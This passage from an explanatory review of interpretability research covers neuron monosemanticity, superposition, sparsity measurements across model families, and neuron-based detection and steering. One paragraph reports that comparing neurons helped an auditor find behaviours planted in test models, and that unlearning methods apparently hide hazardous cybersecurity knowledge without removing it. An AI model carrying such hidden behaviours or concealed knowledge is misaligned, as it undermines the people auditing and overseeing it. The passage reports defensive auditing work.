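A neuron can also be polysemantic without crowding or growth. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features may be perpendicular to one another without lining up with the neurons. If two features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

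Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In the 2023 OpenAI project he started, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

The new percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations also cover other voyages and steam engines, and says the share changes with the cut-off for weak activations. The idea of recursive generalisation makes counting harder, because if "do it yourself" is an offshoot of "iy", a determined reader could link many concepts that look unrelated. Having people rate neurons and random directions without knowing which is which would help to settle this.

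In smaller models, a much lower share of neurons appears to be readable. *Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 neurons in one layer of a language model that are readable on their own and classes about 3,040 as entangled. *DUNE* (2026) examines three neurons in the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. One responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and another to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The automated description of the second neuron still scored 0.93, so a high score does not show that a neuron responds to only one kind of text. Cammarata's figures are for a model more than a hundred times larger, and these cases may only show that small models are a poor guide to it.

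Other researchers quoted in the same news summary were less impressed than the online commenters. Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

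### Predicting a neuron from its description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, states the claim in a testable form. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

When the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top 3% or the bottom 3% of its range, so weak activations have little effect on the model, even if they are unreadable.

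They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had either a single group or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were still polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second group for tornadoes.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in several ways:

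- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- An agent wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

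The simulation test is the most demanding of these, because it measures whether a description captures the parts of the neuron's behavior that the model depends on. The 95% figure is easier to achieve. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't, fewer than 2% of the passages the judge picks out will contain a real firing. Using random text for comparison also makes the test easier, since a description can be less precise if it only has to distinguish text about Colorado from random text rather than from text about Utah.

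Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as a baseline. This comparison is essential because automated descriptions have scored well even for networks with random weights.

All these results depend on the texts used. A neuron that has one function in web text might well have another in a jailbreak. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability matters most when a model meets something unfamiliar, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Under the proposed standard, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

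### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model, so the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). The group counted how many neurons each model needed at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

The share fell with size in all four families of dense models (those without experts). In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

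| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Some of the increase comes from larger models having more layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so its total averages about 4,600 neurons per layer, compared with fewer than 800 in the smallest model.

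Even Goodfire's own model looks less sparse when the count includes a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left out. This raises the share from 7.8% to about 18% under their rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

The neurons may look selective partly because the router has already grouped the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where an expert's tokens have less in common.

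A 2.9% rise in loss is not negligible for a large model either. If the normal loss is 2, the rise is about 0.06, or about a third of the 0.18 rise that made GPT-4's reconstructed activations seem poor in the earlier illustration.

These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons that control subject-verb agreement, because Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that affect the choice between two forms of a verb, while inneratom-ai looked for all the neurons needed for the model's whole prediction. Neurons can work well for narrow questions, but a complete explanation of one token in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of them. The group has invited corrections from Goodfire and is planning a labelling study of the 90% claim.

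### Detecting and steering without training

Shone and Dunlap did their work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Anthropic published it. They looked at what each neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire, using the Jacobian lens to read the vector it writes. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This test would not flag the "John" neuron, although its inputs are unrelated, so the figure does not estimate how many neurons have a single function in Cammarata's sense. The test might also miss contributions that the lens cannot name.

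They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Neurons in different layers are therefore easier to relate than one might expect from the separate dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn for each layer.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. Each neuron's contribution may be readable, but someone still has to explain how the contributions combine to produce the answer, which is the question Cammarata leaves open.

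In their second post, Shone and Dunlap test neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their outputs. The chosen neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled data, but generally better than keyword and similarity search. For steering, Shone and Dunlap report that adding a neuron's output vector worked about as well as trained methods. Sparse autoencoders did less well in the steering comparisons, and they need a dictionary, which this method does not.

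Comparing neurons can also show what further training has changed in a model, because each neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one. Such comparisons helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had planted in test models. They also suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge hide that knowledge without removing it.

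The anonymous *Neuron Persona Library* steered Qwen3-8B with each of its 442,368 neurons separately, adding either the vector the neuron writes or the opposite vector, then asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was something other than an AI. One reply was "I am a smallpox virus." The added vectors were 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector, far longer than what one neuron would normally add. The experiment therefore shows how the model responds to a large change in a neuron's direction, which may differ from what the neuron does on ordinary text.

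### Whether superposition survives

Superposition could still occur in the residual stream of large models even if most of their neurons each have one job. The main toy network of 2022 had no neurons in its middle layer, so it models the residual stream more than the MLP layers. The later evidence from token directions in large models also concerns the residual stream.

If each neuron represented a single concept, superposition in the residual stream would be hard to avoid. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons that all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 108 neurons per dimension. Unless those neurons represent only a few thousand distinct concepts in total, the stream has to hold more features than it has dimensions.

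Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the residual stream needs compression far more than the neurons do, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites the parameter decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language model, which found fewer active parts than neurons in the MLP layers. This last argument is weaker, because repeated runs of that method agree only partly and its training favours using few parts.

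The new findings conflict more directly with the toy experiment in which five neurons became polysemantic. That result still holds for that toy network, but the network's features were independent, so its neurons had no related concepts to group together. The clusters of related words in the toy network trained on Wikipedia text are closer to what Cammarata describes in small image classifiers. The disagreement is mainly about whether the conditions that made those five neurons polysemantic also occur in large models. A toy network with both neurons and realistically correlated features would test this more directly than the existing evidence on either side.
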